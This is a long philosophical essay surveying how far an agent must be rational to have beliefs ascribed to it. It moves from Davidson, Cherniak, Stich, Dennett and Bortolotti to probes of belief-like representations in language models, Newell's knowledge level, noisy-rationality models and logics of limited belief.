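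Cherniak overstated his disagreement with Davidson. He read Davidson as requiring ideal consistency, because Davidson could not make sense of a man who preferred a to b, b to c and c to a. But Davidson also asked only for "a large degree of rationality and consistency", and his comparison with measuring rods puts perfection in the theory rather than in the agent. Both thought that a creature with no rationality would have no beliefs. The remaining dispute is whether the standard itself should be perfect. The example of the club player who loses a won game of chess supports Cherniak's view, since we judge her by what she could have worked out.

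### Stich and Dennett on ordinary mistakes

The intentional stance is Dennett's strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with the beliefs and desires it ought to have. A chess player takes this stance towards a computer when she works out the best reply to her move and expects the computer to make it. In *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, first published in 1981, Stich (2011) objected that the stance leaves no way to describe people's mistakes. An astronaut might set the controls wrongly and send his craft into a spin because he slipped in a calculation he had to do by hand, or because he forgot to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. These are ordinary explanations, but neither makes sense if the astronaut's beliefs are by definition the ones he ought to have.

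Stich found two lines of defence in Dennett's writings. The "hard line" is that when people fall short of perfect rationality, we cannot coherently describe them in terms of beliefs and must turn to how their brains are built. Stich thought this was plainly wrong about what we do. If a boy at a lemonade stand gives him two cents too little in change, his first thought is that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that the boy thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents or is a cheat. Psychologists who study errors in reasoning describe their subjects in the same way, and their hypotheses would be incoherent if the hard line were correct.

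Dennett had also appealed to evolution, which he expected to produce creatures with mostly true beliefs and sensible ways of forming them. Stich replied that natural selection favours beliefs that help an animal survive and reproduce, and that false beliefs sometimes do this better than true ones. For example, an animal that falls ill once and then avoids everything resembling what it ate will be wrong about many harmless foods, but it will lose very little if food is plentiful.

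The "soft line" gives up part of the ideal of perfect rationality. We start with the theory of a perfectly rational agent, construct versions of it with particular defects of memory or reasoning, and find out which version best predicts a given person. Stich preferred this approach but thought the perfect agent was unnecessary to it, because in ordinary life we compare other people with ourselves. On his account, to say that someone believes that *p* is to say that they are in a state similar to the one that would lead us to say "*p*" sincerely. One way the states can be similar is in the inferences they enter into.

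Two factory workers each fail to draw a conclusion from what they believe, so a strict standard of closure treats them alike, but we react to them differently. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt a dangerous operation although his data entail an equation that any competent engineer would recognise as a warning. The proof that the data entail it depends on a theorem that nobody discovered until six months after the resulting explosion, and we have no trouble saying what Oscar believed. Otto has memorised the rule that he must order an evacuation if the red light flashes. He is paying attention and sees it flash, but claims that it never occurred to him to order one. In his case, we start looking for a hidden motive or for something he didn't know. Stich explained the difference by saying that we can imagine making Oscar's mistake but not Otto's.

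However, the difficulty of the inferences explains the two cases equally well. Oscar's inference was infeasible and Otto's was about as easy as an inference can be, so Cherniak's theory implies the same verdicts without relying on likeness. The two theories differ over an agent who reasons well but strangely. Someone who saw at a glance every consequence of the rules of chess would be more rational than any grandmaster, but the inferences surrounding her belief that her queen is safe would be quite unlike ours. On Stich's account, perfect rationality itself could therefore make an agent's beliefs hard to ascribe.

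Dennett (1981), in *Making Sense of Ourselves*, replied that he used "rational" as a general term of approval for good thinking, which no existing formal theory fully captures. He did not mean deductive closure or perfect consistency. He then filled in the story of the lemonade stand. A glass costs twelve cents, the customer pays with a quarter, and the boy hands back eleven cents. When the customer points this out, we expect the boy to hand over two more. We also expect him to be surprised, because we take him to believe that he gave the right change; to apologise, because we take him to want to be honest; and to see the point at once, because we take him to know that 25 − 12 is 13. All these predictions treat him as rational.

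They leave open what he believed as he counted out the coins. He may have thought for a moment that the answer was eleven, or lost count of the pennies. Dennett held that an error like this may have no precise description in terms of beliefs. He also doubted that putting ourselves in someone else's place could replace a theory of how beliefs work. If I pretend to be a suspension bridge and ask myself what I will do when the wind blows, my answer depends on how much I know about bridges. He saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different.

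Stich has the better argument about perfect rationality. Dennett's reply abandons closure and consistency, which had made the astronaut and the boy impossible to describe, but without them it is hard to say what the stance requires. Stich had asked whether Descartes ought to have believed his own theory of vortices, and whether a frog ought to believe that there is a fly to its right or only that there is food there. "Good thinking" gives no clear answer to either question. However, the lemonade seller's mistake is intelligible only as a slip by a boy who otherwise knows how prices and change work, which supports Dennett on the weaker claim that ascribing beliefs requires *some* rationality. Stich's account doesn't refute that claim because, as he said, we take ourselves to be roughly rational, so anyone sufficiently like us will be roughly rational too.

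The suspension bridge argument is stronger for machines than for people. Alvin Goldman (1989), in *Interpretation Psychologized*, answered that a person can predict someone else's decision by feeding pretended beliefs into her own reasoning. She needs no theory of reasoning, provided that her mind works like the other person's. But nobody plans routes the way the delivery robot does. If the robot makes a mistake that no person would make, we learn little by imagining ourselves in its place, and we need to know either what a sensible robot would do or how this one goes wrong.

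### Delusions and the background of rationality

Stich agreed with Dennett that we stop ascribing beliefs to people whose irrationality is extreme or unfamiliar. Lisa Bortolotti disputes even that. Her evidence comes from delusions such as Capgras, in which people believe that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, and Cotard, in which people believe that they are dead. Andrew Young and Kate Leafhead (1996) described a Cotard patient, JK, who said she was dead but agreed that she could feel her heart beating. When her interviewer suggested that this was evidence that she was alive, she answered that it could not be, because she was dead and could still feel it.

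In *Delusions and the Background of Rationality* (2005), Bortolotti used delusions to challenge the background argument that we can ascribe irrational beliefs only to someone who is mostly rational. Davidson had explained how people can hold contradictory beliefs by supposing that they keep them apart, and he thought that anyone with beliefs was committed to consistency and to weighing all the evidence. People with delusions often keep them after being shown contrary evidence, and some show no discomfort at the conflict. Bortolotti concluded that they fail Davidson's test for a rational background, yet their doctors and families have no difficulty saying what they believe.

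They also use the delusion to predict what the person will do. If a woman believes an impostor is living in her house, we can expect her to lock the bedroom door and perhaps call the police. Bortolotti defended the general point in *Can We Interpret Irrational Behavior?* (2004). In *Delusions and Three Myths of Irrational Belief* (2018), she added that beliefs with the same faults as delusions are common, so we can't set delusions aside as rare exceptions in otherwise rational minds.

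She also explains failures of interpretation differently, arguing that they happen because the interpreter knows too little about the agent. Suppose a visitor walks round every building three times before going in. He may have an excellent reason, but we can't say what he believes until we learn about his customs or his errand. A neighbour who thinks that the number 13 is out to get him is much less rational but much easier to predict. Once we know about his fear, we can predict that he will refuse to board the number 13 bus.

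Defenders of charity can reply that the neighbour and the woman with the impostor are locally rational. Given what the woman believes, locking the door is sensible. She also knows what husbands, doors and police officers are, and without such knowledge her delusion would not be about an impostor in her house. If this reply is right, Bortolotti's cases show only that a belief can lack the right connection to evidence while remaining properly connected to action and other beliefs.

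We can test the reply by taking away the woman's remaining connections one at a time. If no photograph or blood test makes any difference to her but she still locks the door, we say that she believes an impostor has moved in. If she also never wonders where her real husband is or whether he is safe, as happens with some people who have the delusion, the ascription sounds less certain. She might also eat with the man, sleep beside him and kiss him goodbye in the morning, while still saying that he is an impostor. Philosophers disagree about whether such patients believe what they say. Gregory Currie has suggested that some delusions are imaginings that people mistake for beliefs, while Bortolotti points out that ordinary beliefs often fail to guide action too, as when a man who believes that smoking will kill him lights a cigarette. Finally, if she applied the word "impostor" to the kettle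 and to Tuesdays as readily as to her husband, nobody could say what she believed about him.

We become less confident in ascribing a belief as it loses its rational connections, as the charitable reply predicts. But our confidence falls gradually, and no single connection seems essential, which fits Cherniak's cluster better than a demand that most of a person's beliefs be rational. Bortolotti is right that not every belief has to respond to evidence. Her opponents' thesis, however, can't be false if they count any connection that helps us predict someone as local rationality, because every successful ascription will then display some. To make a substantial claim, they have to name the connections in advance, as this test does with action and further inference.

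The appeal to missing information also has a limit. Suppose we have the complete program of a machine that prints grammatical sentences at random. We know everything relevant to what it prints, but we still can't ascribe beliefs to it, because its sentences have no pattern for beliefs to explain. More information helps with the visitor and the neighbour because it shows how their beliefs, aims and actions fit together.

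### Weaker standards for machines

Cherniak's condition is easy to apply to a machine whose design we know. Suppose the robot's route planner finds the exact shortest round for up to twelve addresses and an approximate one for more. Then a poor round is evidence against the robot's believing its map if it covers three addresses, but not if it covers two hundred. An engineer can work out what is feasible for this robot without asking what would be feasible for a person. She has much less information about what is feasible for a language model, since nobody wrote its methods of reasoning by hand and its difficulties may differ from ours.

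Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, therefore look inside the model. They ask when one of its internal representations, a pattern in the numbers it computes while processing a sentence, deserves to count as belief-like. Researchers search for such patterns with a probe, a small program that they train to read off from those numbers whether the model treats the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

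- **Accuracy.** The representation should mostly mark true sentences as true, at least on matters where we expect the model to be well informed.
- **Coherence.** What it marks as true should fit together. If it gives a sentence a high value, it should give the sentence's negation a low one.
- **Uniformity.** The model should represent truth in the same way across subjects, so that a probe which works for cities also works for chemistry.
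- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation in producing its output, so that changing the representation changes what the model says or does.

An engineer could check the last condition in the delivery robot by switching the drawbridge entry from "up" to "down" and seeing whether the robot changes its route. She could check uniformity by seeing whether the robot marks closed streets the same way it marks raised bridges.

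None of the conditions is enough alone. A probe that gives the value 1 to every sentence without a "not" and 0 to every sentence with one is coherent about each sentence and its negation, since the two values always add up to 1, but its values don't depend on what the model takes to be true. Accuracy can also mislead. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Levinstein and Herrmann tested probes that other researchers had trained to recognise true statements, and found that the probes often failed on simple negations of statements of the same kind. If a probe recognises "Paris is in France" as true but misclassifies "Paris is not in France", it has probably found something other than the model's view of where Paris is.

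The four conditions retain much of Davidson's view. Accuracy resembles his assumption that speakers are mostly right about what is in plain view, and coherence and use correspond to the connections that give a belief its content. Uniformity is new, and it doesn't require rationality. An agent could reason impeccably about both cities and chemistry while storing its beliefs about them in different forms, so it is harder to see why a lack of uniformity should count against its having beliefs. It may count only against a researcher's claim to have found them all with one probe. All four conditions come in degrees, so Dennett's question about where to draw the line applies here too. The proposal sets no threshold, but it lets researchers identify in which respect a representation falls short.

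Incoherence is a fault only in something that ought to be coherent. A library isn't irrational because two of its books contradict each other. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber et al., 2024) concludes that norms of coherence apply to some language models but not to others. The difference might depend on what a model is trained to do. A model trained only to continue text does its job properly when it continues a flat-earth pamphlet with flat-earth claims and an astronomy textbook with astronomy. A model trained further to answer questions truthfully has gone wrong if it tells one user that the earth is flat and another that it is round.

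Hofweber and his co-authors also proposed measuring how strongly a model believes something by the probabilities it assigns to possible next words, particularly words of assent. The choice of measure matters to Goldstein's argument that language models are bound to be incoherent. In his example of A, B and "A or B", the model's printed answers contradict one another although the probabilities behind them are coherent. If those probabilities of assent are the model's degrees of belief, then its beliefs are coherent too, and the contradiction arises when the probabilities are converted into one-word answers.

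## Why modellers start from a perfectly rational agent

Modellers have mostly defended the assumption of perfect rationality on practical grounds. They often know little about how an agent works inside, and the assumption lets them predict what it will do from what it knows and wants. They may therefore find the assumption useful even if they accept that agents can have beliefs without being perfectly rational.

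### Predicting a chess computer

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways a chess player could try to predict a computer's reply to her next move. From the physical stance, she would trace the electric currents through the machine until it printed a move. This would work in principle, but the calculation is hopelessly long, and people mostly use this stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that a computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, she would follow the program's instructions and assume that every part works as designed. Dennett thought the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. From the intentional stance, she would work out the computer's best move and expect the computer to make it.

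A chess player who predicts a computer's move from the intentional stance assumes that the machine works as designed and that its design is the best possible one for its goals. She also needs to know those goals and what information the machine has. If it has information that she is too fond of exchanging knights and bishops, its best move may exploit this. Her prediction can fail if she is wrong about any of this, if several moves are equally good, or if she plays too badly to find the best one. Dennett called such predictions "precarious" but observed that they came true often enough to be useful.

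The player in this example in effect assumes that the computer plays about as well as she would with time to think, rather than perfectly. If a position is lost against perfect play, all legal moves are equally bad, and a perfect player who cared only about the result might make any of them. She can predict more than that because she also ascribes smaller goals to the machine, such as winning pieces, and uses her own idea of a good move. Chess programs now play far better than any person, so a human opponent can predict that the program will win but often can't predict its next move.

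Assuming that an agent is rational lets modellers predict its behaviour while knowing very little about it. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, we know which way it will go without having studied mice in mazes. The prediction also carries over to new circumstances. Suppose a trainer teaches a mouse to take four steps at a signal and press a bar for food, then moves the bar an inch further away. A law linking the signal to those movements would predict that the mouse takes four steps and pokes its nose into empty air. If we instead assume that the mouse wants food and believes the bar will provide it, we expect it to take a fifth step.

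Dennett also gave a practical argument for deductive closure, the assumption that an agent believes whatever follows from its beliefs. Without this assumption, he argued, ascribing beliefs to an agent wouldn't help us predict its behaviour, because we couldn't rule out its doing something "utterly stupid" in spite of them. For example, a mouse that believes "there is a cat to the left" and "if there is a cat to the left, I had better not go left" has to conclude that it had better not go left. But predicting that the mouse will avoid the left depends only on that one inference, so the argument supports Cherniak's requirement that an agent make some of the useful inferences. Dennett agreed that no actual system believes every logical truth.

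### Starting at the top and revising downwards

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, later set out the intentional stance as a series of steps, which Jago quotes:

1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose.
3. Work out what it ought to want, on the same considerations.
4. Predict that it will act to further its goals in the light of its beliefs.

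The modeller starts by assuming that the agent believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, then "revises downwards as circumstances dictate". She stops when the modelled agent is just rational enough to reach the conclusions that matter for its task.

Dennett observed that when a prediction fails, people usually revise what they think the agent knows or wants before they question its rationality. If a delivery robot heads for a raised drawbridge, an engineer will probably suppose that the bridge-keeper's message never arrived, or that the robot is also trying to save its battery. She will suspect its reasoning only if these explanations fail. This order is sensible when lost messages are common and easy to check for, but it is also risky, because an engineer who is free to invent beliefs and desires can make almost any behaviour look rational.

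Dennett illustrated revision with a creature that follows *modus ponens*, the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B", on some subjects but not on others. The modeller replaces the general rule with a separate one for each subject on which the creature draws the conclusion. Each correction makes prediction take more work, since she can no longer rely on beliefs, desires and actions going together as they should. After enough corrections, she will be describing the creature's design and no longer assuming rationality at all. So starting from perfect rationality saves work only if the agent needs few corrections. Jago objects that the instruction to revise downwards includes no measure of rationality and no method for reducing it, so the modeller is left to remove beliefs as she pleases. Several logics of belief are meant to supply a method.

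A successful prediction from the intentional stance reveals little about how an agent works. Dennett was willing to bet that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, more than nine hundred would answer thirty-five. He would have made much the same bet about Martians, because the prediction relies on their being well designed and wanting to get the answer right. Its success therefore can't confirm any theory of how mathematicians multiply. He called intentional theory "vacuous as psychology" because it takes for granted the intelligence that psychologists have to explain. He compared this assumption to a loan. A scientist who says one part of the brain sends a message to another has assumed a reader clever enough to understand it, and she repays the loan when she finds a mechanism that does the job without one. Kirsh (1983) examined a similar programme for cognitive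 science, in which researchers first interpret a system as a rational being with knowledge and goals and then infer what design could produce them.

### The thermostat

McCarthy said his reasons for ascribing beliefs to machines were very similar to Dennett's, but he did not start from perfect rationality. His simplest example is a thermostat that turns the heating on when the room is a degree below the set temperature and off when it is a degree above. He gave it three possible beliefs, "the room is too cold", "the room is too hot" and "the room is OK", and the goal that the room should be OK. He did not ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heating is on or who won the battle of Waterloo.

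McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat. He chose the example because it shows clearly what ascribing beliefs involves, and he found a modest benefit even there, since the same beliefs and goal describe thermostats that measure temperature by different mechanisms. The benefit grows with the complexity of the machine. If a shared computer won't run a user's program, an engineer can check whether it believes that the user doesn't want to run the program, has just run it, or has used up their quota.

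The thermostat's beliefs are not deductively closed. When it believes the room is too cold, it does not also believe that either the room is too cold or Napoleon won at Waterloo. Yet ascribing these beliefs to it predicts everything a working thermostat does. McCarthy's criteria for a good ascription are modest. The beliefs should include the sufficiently "obvious" consequences of some of the others and be as consistent as possible, and the machine's behaviour should be "somewhat rational". He also preferred to ascribe as few beliefs as would account for the behaviour, which counts against deductive closure because closure adds endless beliefs that do not help explain it.

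McCarthy also thought that Dennett had credited chess programs with richer minds than they had. The programs' beliefs were almost always about particular positions, and they had almost no general beliefs about chess, which explained many of their weaknesses. An opponent who knew this could predict some mistakes that she would miss if she predicted the program's play by looking for the best move.

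### The knowledge level

Engineers can describe a computer at several levels, such as electrical circuits, logical operations or a program. In *The Knowledge Level* (1982), the AI researcher Allen Newell proposed a further level above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with knowledge, goals and possible actions. Its behaviour obeys what he called the principle of rationality: if the agent knows that one of its actions will lead to one of its goals, it selects that action.

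The principle doesn't define a best action, so Newell added further rules. If two actions lead to the same goal, both are candidates, and if the agent has two goals, it keeps only the candidates that serve both. Suppose the delivery robot wants to arrive by noon, and can do so by taking the drawbridge, the stone bridge or the ferry. It also wants to avoid steep streets, and can do so by taking the stone bridge or staying in the depot. Only the stone bridge serves both goals. But if the robot also wants to keep off bridges, no action serves all three goals, and these rules yield no prediction.

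Newell considered adding preferences and expected values, as decision theorists do, but denied that any such principle would always determine what an agent does. He took an example from Frank Stockton's story *The Lady, or the Tiger?*, in which a princess must signal to her lover which of two doors to open. Behind one is a tiger, and behind the other is a beautiful rival whom he will have to marry. Even if we knew everything the princess knows and wants, we might not be able to predict which door she chooses. Newell concluded that descriptions at the knowledge level are radically incomplete, since whole ranges of behaviour may be predictable only from the program.

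Newell nevertheless kept deductive closure. If a set of sentences describes what an agent knows, the observer should also ascribe to the agent everything that follows from them. Newell agreed that people can't know all of this, but defended the assumption as an approximation. It predicts poorly whether someone will remember a telephone number she has just looked up, or what she will know about new mathematical axioms after a short time with them. It works well for predicting that she can find her own bedroom or, if she knows arithmetic, add a column of numbers. Where it fails, the modeller has to study how the agent's program searches for answers.

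Newell ascribes to an agent every conclusion that follows from its knowledge, because an observer who doesn't know how the agent processes information can't set a limit in advance. A chess position raises endless questions, such as whether the queen can take a pawn, and whether it could do so if the bishop moved. The observer can't tell which of these the agent will consider, so she assumes that it finds whatever it needs. This is the best practical argument for assuming perfect rationality, because any lower standard seems to require information that she lacks. But she often has some of that information. Without knowing anything about a chess beginner's brain, she can tell that he will overlook long combinations. Newell also says that the observer predicts what an agent will do by imagining that she has its goals and working out what she would do. If so, she can ascribe only the conclusions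 that she can reach herself.

Engineers can also use the ideal as a target. *Towards the Knowledge Level in Soar* (Rosenbloom, Newell and Laird, 1989) describes a program architecture intended for general intelligence. It defines a program as generally intelligent if it behaves almost as a perfect knowledge-level agent would, across a wide enough range of knowledge and goals.

### Logics of belief, desire and intention

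Software designers took the ideal from belief-desire-intention logics, which specify how an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions should fit together. These logics are based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of limited agents. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) argues that people need intentions partly because they have little time to think. Once a robot has chosen the stone bridge, for example, it can plan the rest of its round without comparing the bridges again at every corner.

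Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990) and Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff's *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (1991) turned this idea into formal logics. Both papers represent belief by possible worlds, as Hintikka had, so their agents believe everything that follows from their beliefs. Rao and Georgeff also gave desires and intentions their own sets of possible worlds, so their agents desire everything that follows from their desires and intend everything that follows from their intentions. If an agent intends to deliver a parcel, it also intends to deliver the parcel or sink the ferry, because the second is true in every world where the first is. However, their agents need not intend the side effects they expect. A robot may intend to cross a bridge and believe that crossing will wear down its wheels without intending to wear them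 down.

Programmers reintroduce the limits when they build working systems. Rao and Georgeff's *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995) describes a system that stored only simple facts about the current state of the world, with no "or" or "if", and used plans its programmers had written in advance. The logics can still serve as specifications. For example, a designer can require a robot to drop a goal once it believes the goal is impossible, and treat it as a fault if the robot carries on because it missed an obvious inference.

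### The comparison with frictionless planes

Defenders of perfect rationality often compare it with the frictionless planes of elementary physics. Without friction, a block slides down a 30-degree slope with an acceleration of 4.9 metres per second squared. With a coefficient of friction of 0.05, the figure is about 4.5. The idealisation is harmless here because friction changes the answer only slightly and a student can correct for it by subtracting one known term. But it cannot explain why a parked car stays on a hill, because friction holds the car there.

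Perfect rationality is harmless in the same way when the agent needs only easy inferences. Crediting the robot with every theorem of arithmetic doesn't change our prediction of which bridge it will take. But the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from arithmetic that most people know, so an ideal agent would be certain of it and collect the money. Most people would fail, and no small correction to the ideal would predict that. The textbook also points out that two ideal chess players who cared only about winning would never start a game, because they would agree to a draw or one of them would resign before the first move.

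Assuming perfect rationality also removes any reason to plan. In the earlier example, the robot's journey takes 20 minutes by the stone bridge and 37 on average by the drawbridge. An ideal robot is already certain that the stone bridge is better, so if it stopped for two minutes to compare the routes, it would only lengthen its journey to 22 minutes. It would have no use for a calculator or a mathematical proof either. A model of such robots therefore can't explain why real ones use time and memory for planning, or how much they should use.

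Decision theory specifies which action an agent should choose, not how the agent should arrive at the choice. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* observes that a musician who tried to compute the expected utility of every possible next note would probably ruin the performance. Habits and rules of thumb can be good ways of choosing what is best. Critics of perfect rationality often cite evidence that people rely on them, but this does not by itself show that people choose badly. The argument applies only where habit produces the right action, and habit cannot solve some problems, such as factorising 82,717.

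The philosopher Robert Stalnaker considered why we might idealise belief in *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, I* (1991). He rejected the view that the idealisation is a harmless simplification, because an agent who already believed every consequence of its beliefs would have no use for deductive reasoning, which is too important a part of having beliefs to leave out. The ideal might instead be a norm, but a limited agent that tried to meet it would waste its time, like Cherniak's man checking his beliefs below the dam. Or the logic might describe the information implicit in an agent's beliefs. We would then need a further account of which parts of that information the agent can use, because those are the parts that explain what it does.

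Jago uses the ideal in this limited way, to describe an agent's commitments. These are everything that follows from its judgements. A student who accepts some axioms but rejects a theorem that follows from them is committed to the theorem without believing it. If we show her the proof, we can expect her to change her mind about either the axioms or the theorem.

### Noisy rationality

Machine-learning researchers usually correct the ideal by adding random error. In a noisily rational model, better actions are more likely but never certain. If U(a) is the value of action a, given the agent's beliefs and desires, the probability that the agent takes it is proportional to exp(β × U(a)):

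Pr(a) = exp(β × U(a)) / Σ_b exp(β × U(b)),

where the sum runs over every available action b, and β, which is zero or more, sets how reliably the agent chooses well. Suppose there are two actions, with values 2 and 1. At β = 0 the agent takes the better one with probability 0.50, because both exponentials equal 1. At β = 1 the probability is e² / (e² + e), or about 0.73, and at β = 5 it is about 0.99. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes a perfect chooser. Smolin and Wilder's rule for language models similarly has perfect choice as its limit.

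The noise allows a modeller to learn from an agent that makes mistakes. On one of the engineer's two theories about an entry in the robot's map, the robot chose well on eighteen mornings out of twenty, and on the other it chose well on eleven. If she assumes perfect choice, she must reject both theories, because a single mistake refutes a theory. If she instead assumes that the better route has the same advantage every morning and that β makes the robot take it nine times in ten, the robot's behaviour is 9⁷, or about 4.8 million, times more probable on the theory with eighteen successes than on the other.

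This correction keeps most of the assumption of perfect rationality. The formula uses the correct value of each action given the agent's beliefs, so the noisy agent in effect reasons perfectly and errs only when it chooses. The probability of a mistake therefore depends on how much worse the other actions are, not on how hard it is to see that they are worse. For example, two chess positions might each have thirty legal moves, of which one wins and the rest draw. In the first position the winning move gives checkmate at once, and in the second it begins a combination twelve moves long. The values are the same, so for any given β the formula gives the same chance of finding the win, but a club player will almost always find the checkmate and usually miss the combination. A modeller could use a different β for each position, but would then need a theory of which positions are hard for this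 player.

Random noise can't represent a systematic mistake either, because when β is zero or more, a worse action is never more probable than a better one. Suppose the robot wants only to be quick and knows how long each of two routes takes, but a fault in its planner makes it always choose the shorter one. Over a hundred mornings, the shorter route is quicker on eighty and slower on twenty. If the routes' values always differ by 1, the β that best fits the whole record is about 1.4, which gives a one-in-five chance of a mistake every morning. The model gets the total number of mistakes right, but doesn't show that they all happen on the twenty mornings when the shorter route is slower. Someone who knew about the fault could predict all hundred choices. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Paul Christiano and colleagues, 2017) describes programs trained on people's comparisons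 of short video clips. It makes a partial correction by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, since people sometimes slip even when one clip is far better. This allows for more slips but still treats them as random.

A modeller who relies on noise may also mistake a fault in the robot's planner for a desire. If she adjusts the goals she attributes to the robot until the formula fits, a liking for short routes for their own sake will match the record perfectly. She would then expect the robot to keep choosing short routes after an engineer had repaired the planner.

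## Weakening the perfect reasoner in logics of belief

Adding random error to an agent's choices does not limit what it believes. Jago gives two examples of the problems that arise without such a limit. Suppose a student sits his first-year logic exam wanting to answer every question and to write only what he believes is true. If we treat him as a perfect reasoner, we will predict that he does very well, but few students get full marks. Similarly, a mathematics student who knows the axioms of a theory would have to believe all its theorems, however complicated, yet mathematicians often find new theorems surprising. Jago concludes that we should ascribe to agents only beliefs that they could assent to, given their cognitive limits.

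To predict the student's answers on his next exam, a modeller needs a rule for working out in advance which conclusions he will miss. Marking the last exam and crossing out the beliefs he turned out not to have would not give her one. Under the rule, he should still be able to draw the easy conclusions, since he is a fairly competent reasoner. Logicians have looked for such a rule since at least the 1970s.

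### Limits on depth and length

In *Impossible Possible Worlds Vindicated* (1975), Hintikka measured an agent's logical competence by the depth of nested quantifiers it can handle. Quantifiers are words such as "every" and "some". "Every customer has some parcel" has a depth of two, because "some" falls within the scope of "every". Veikko Rantala supplied the mathematics in *Urn Models* (1975). He pictured the things a sentence is about as the contents of an urn, and each quantifier as a draw from it. In ordinary logic the contents stay the same, but in some of Rantala's models they can change between draws.

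For example, someone might believe that a town has a barber who shaves exactly the townspeople who do not shave themselves. This is impossible, because the barber would have to shave himself if and only if he did not. To check the sentence with an urn, we draw the barber and then compare him with everyone we could draw next. If he vanishes from the urn after the first draw, we never compare him with himself, and the sentence comes out true. An agent who overlooks the contradiction in effect treats such a changing urn as possible. The sentence has a depth of two, so an agent with a competence of one may accept it. An agent with a competence of two must reject it, because the urns she considers possible stay the same for at least two draws.

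An agent with competence *d* recognises every logical truth up to depth *d* but may miss deeper ones. The modeller can therefore start from a perfect reasoner and lower *d* until her predictions fit. Jago objects that sentences without quantifiers involve no draws, so every agent still believes all the tautologies that truth tables can establish. He also denies that one number can describe a person's competence, since a logician might prove a complex theorem and then have trouble with a corollary that contains fewer quantifiers. Even a model with a low *d* can assume too much of an agent, because the logicians Kahr, Moore and Wang showed in 1962 that no procedure can always tell whether a sentence with three nested quantifiers is contradictory.

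A second method, which Jago considers and rejects, measures the length of the reasoning behind a belief. The modeller draws a network that links each belief to those that support it. Beliefs that come directly from experience have length zero, and any other belief's length is the number of steps in its shortest justification. She then removes the beliefs with the longest justifications until the model fits the agent. This method applies to reasoning with and without quantifiers, but it also assumes that the agent reasons equally well about every subject. Suppose a number theorist has proved a theorem in forty steps but has missed a three-step consequence of the tax rules. We would credit her with every forty-step conclusion about tax if we set the cut-off at forty, and deny that she believes her own theorem if we set it at two. We could set a separate cut-off for each subject, but we would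 then be adjusting the model case by case again.

The length of a justification can also be ambiguous. Suppose the delivery robot believes that a barge is passing, that the drawbridge is up, and that if a barge is passing then the drawbridge is up. It may have learned the conditional from the bridge-keeper, seen the barge and inferred that the drawbridge was up. Or it may have seen both the barge and the raised drawbridge and inferred the conditional, which in classical logic follows from its second part. We cannot tell from the three beliefs alone which inference the robot made or how much rationality we have ascribed to it. An engineer could look this up in the robot's records, but we have no such records for a person.

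### Explicit beliefs and awareness

Other logicians, including Hector Levesque in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), kept the perfect reasoner but distinguished its beliefs from the agent's own. Doyle explains in *Constructive Belief and Rational Representation* (1989) that an agent's explicit beliefs are those it readily assents to. Its implicit beliefs include everything that would have to be true if the explicit ones were. To model explicit beliefs, Levesque replaced possible worlds with "situations", in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither.

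Suppose the robot explicitly believes "a barge is passing" and "either no barge is passing or the drawbridge is up". In a situation where "a barge is passing" is both true and false, these two beliefs are true even if "the drawbridge is up" is not true. If the robot considers that situation possible, it can hold both beliefs without explicitly believing that the drawbridge is up.

Jago (2013), in *The Problem of Rational Knowledge*, objects to this kind of explanation because no rational agent considers such openly contradictory situations possible. A robot can overlook a conclusion without supposing that a barge might be both passing and not passing. Levesque's agents also still reason perfectly in a weaker logic. If the robot explicitly believes that the drawbridge is up, it also explicitly believes that the drawbridge is up or the mayor is a spy, and it explicitly believes everything else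 that the weaker logic lets it derive, however long the derivation. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, give the example of a computer that generates proofs in classical logic. It misses consequences because its time and memory are limited, and it would be wrong to describe it as reasoning perfectly in some other logic.

Kurt Konolige's theory, which Doyle describes, lets the modeller choose a set of sound inference rules for each agent. The set is usually incomplete, so the agent can't draw conclusions that require the missing rules, but it believes everything it can derive with the rules it has. A robot whose only rule was *modus ponens* would believe the conclusion of a ten-thousand-step argument if *modus ponens* justified each step.

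In *Belief, Awareness and Limited Reasoning* (1988), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added a filter. Each agent has an awareness set, a list of sentences that can be of any kind, and it explicitly believes a sentence if two conditions hold:

Bφ is true at *w* if and only if φ is both true at every world the agent considers possible at *w* and in the agent's awareness set at *w*.

In Fagin and Halpern's logic of general awareness, an agent explicitly believes a sentence if it is true in every world the agent considers possible and is also in the agent's awareness set. The first condition is Hintikka's possible-worlds rule, and the second can remove any of the resulting beliefs. A student who believes the axioms need not believe a theorem that is missing from his awareness set. Fagin and Halpern wanted awareness sets to be very flexible, because a program that can derive "φ and ψ" in a given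 time may not be able to derive "ψ and φ" in the same time.

Jago replies that the awareness set alone then explains which conclusions an agent draws. He claims that an agent's beliefs are closed under a rule only if its awareness set is too. That is too strong, because an agent can be aware of a sentence it does not believe, and its awareness set can omit that sentence's consequences without affecting its beliefs. But a narrower version is correct. If ψ follows from an agent's beliefs, it is true in every world the agent considers possible, so the agent believes ψ exactly when ψ is in its awareness set. The worlds therefore cannot explain why the agent draws one conclusion from its beliefs and misses another. Fagin and Halpern suggested that the awareness set might contain the sentences whose truth the agent can determine within a given time or memory limit. Jago thinks this is roughly right,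 but if we have such a limit, we can use it to define the agent's beliefs directly.

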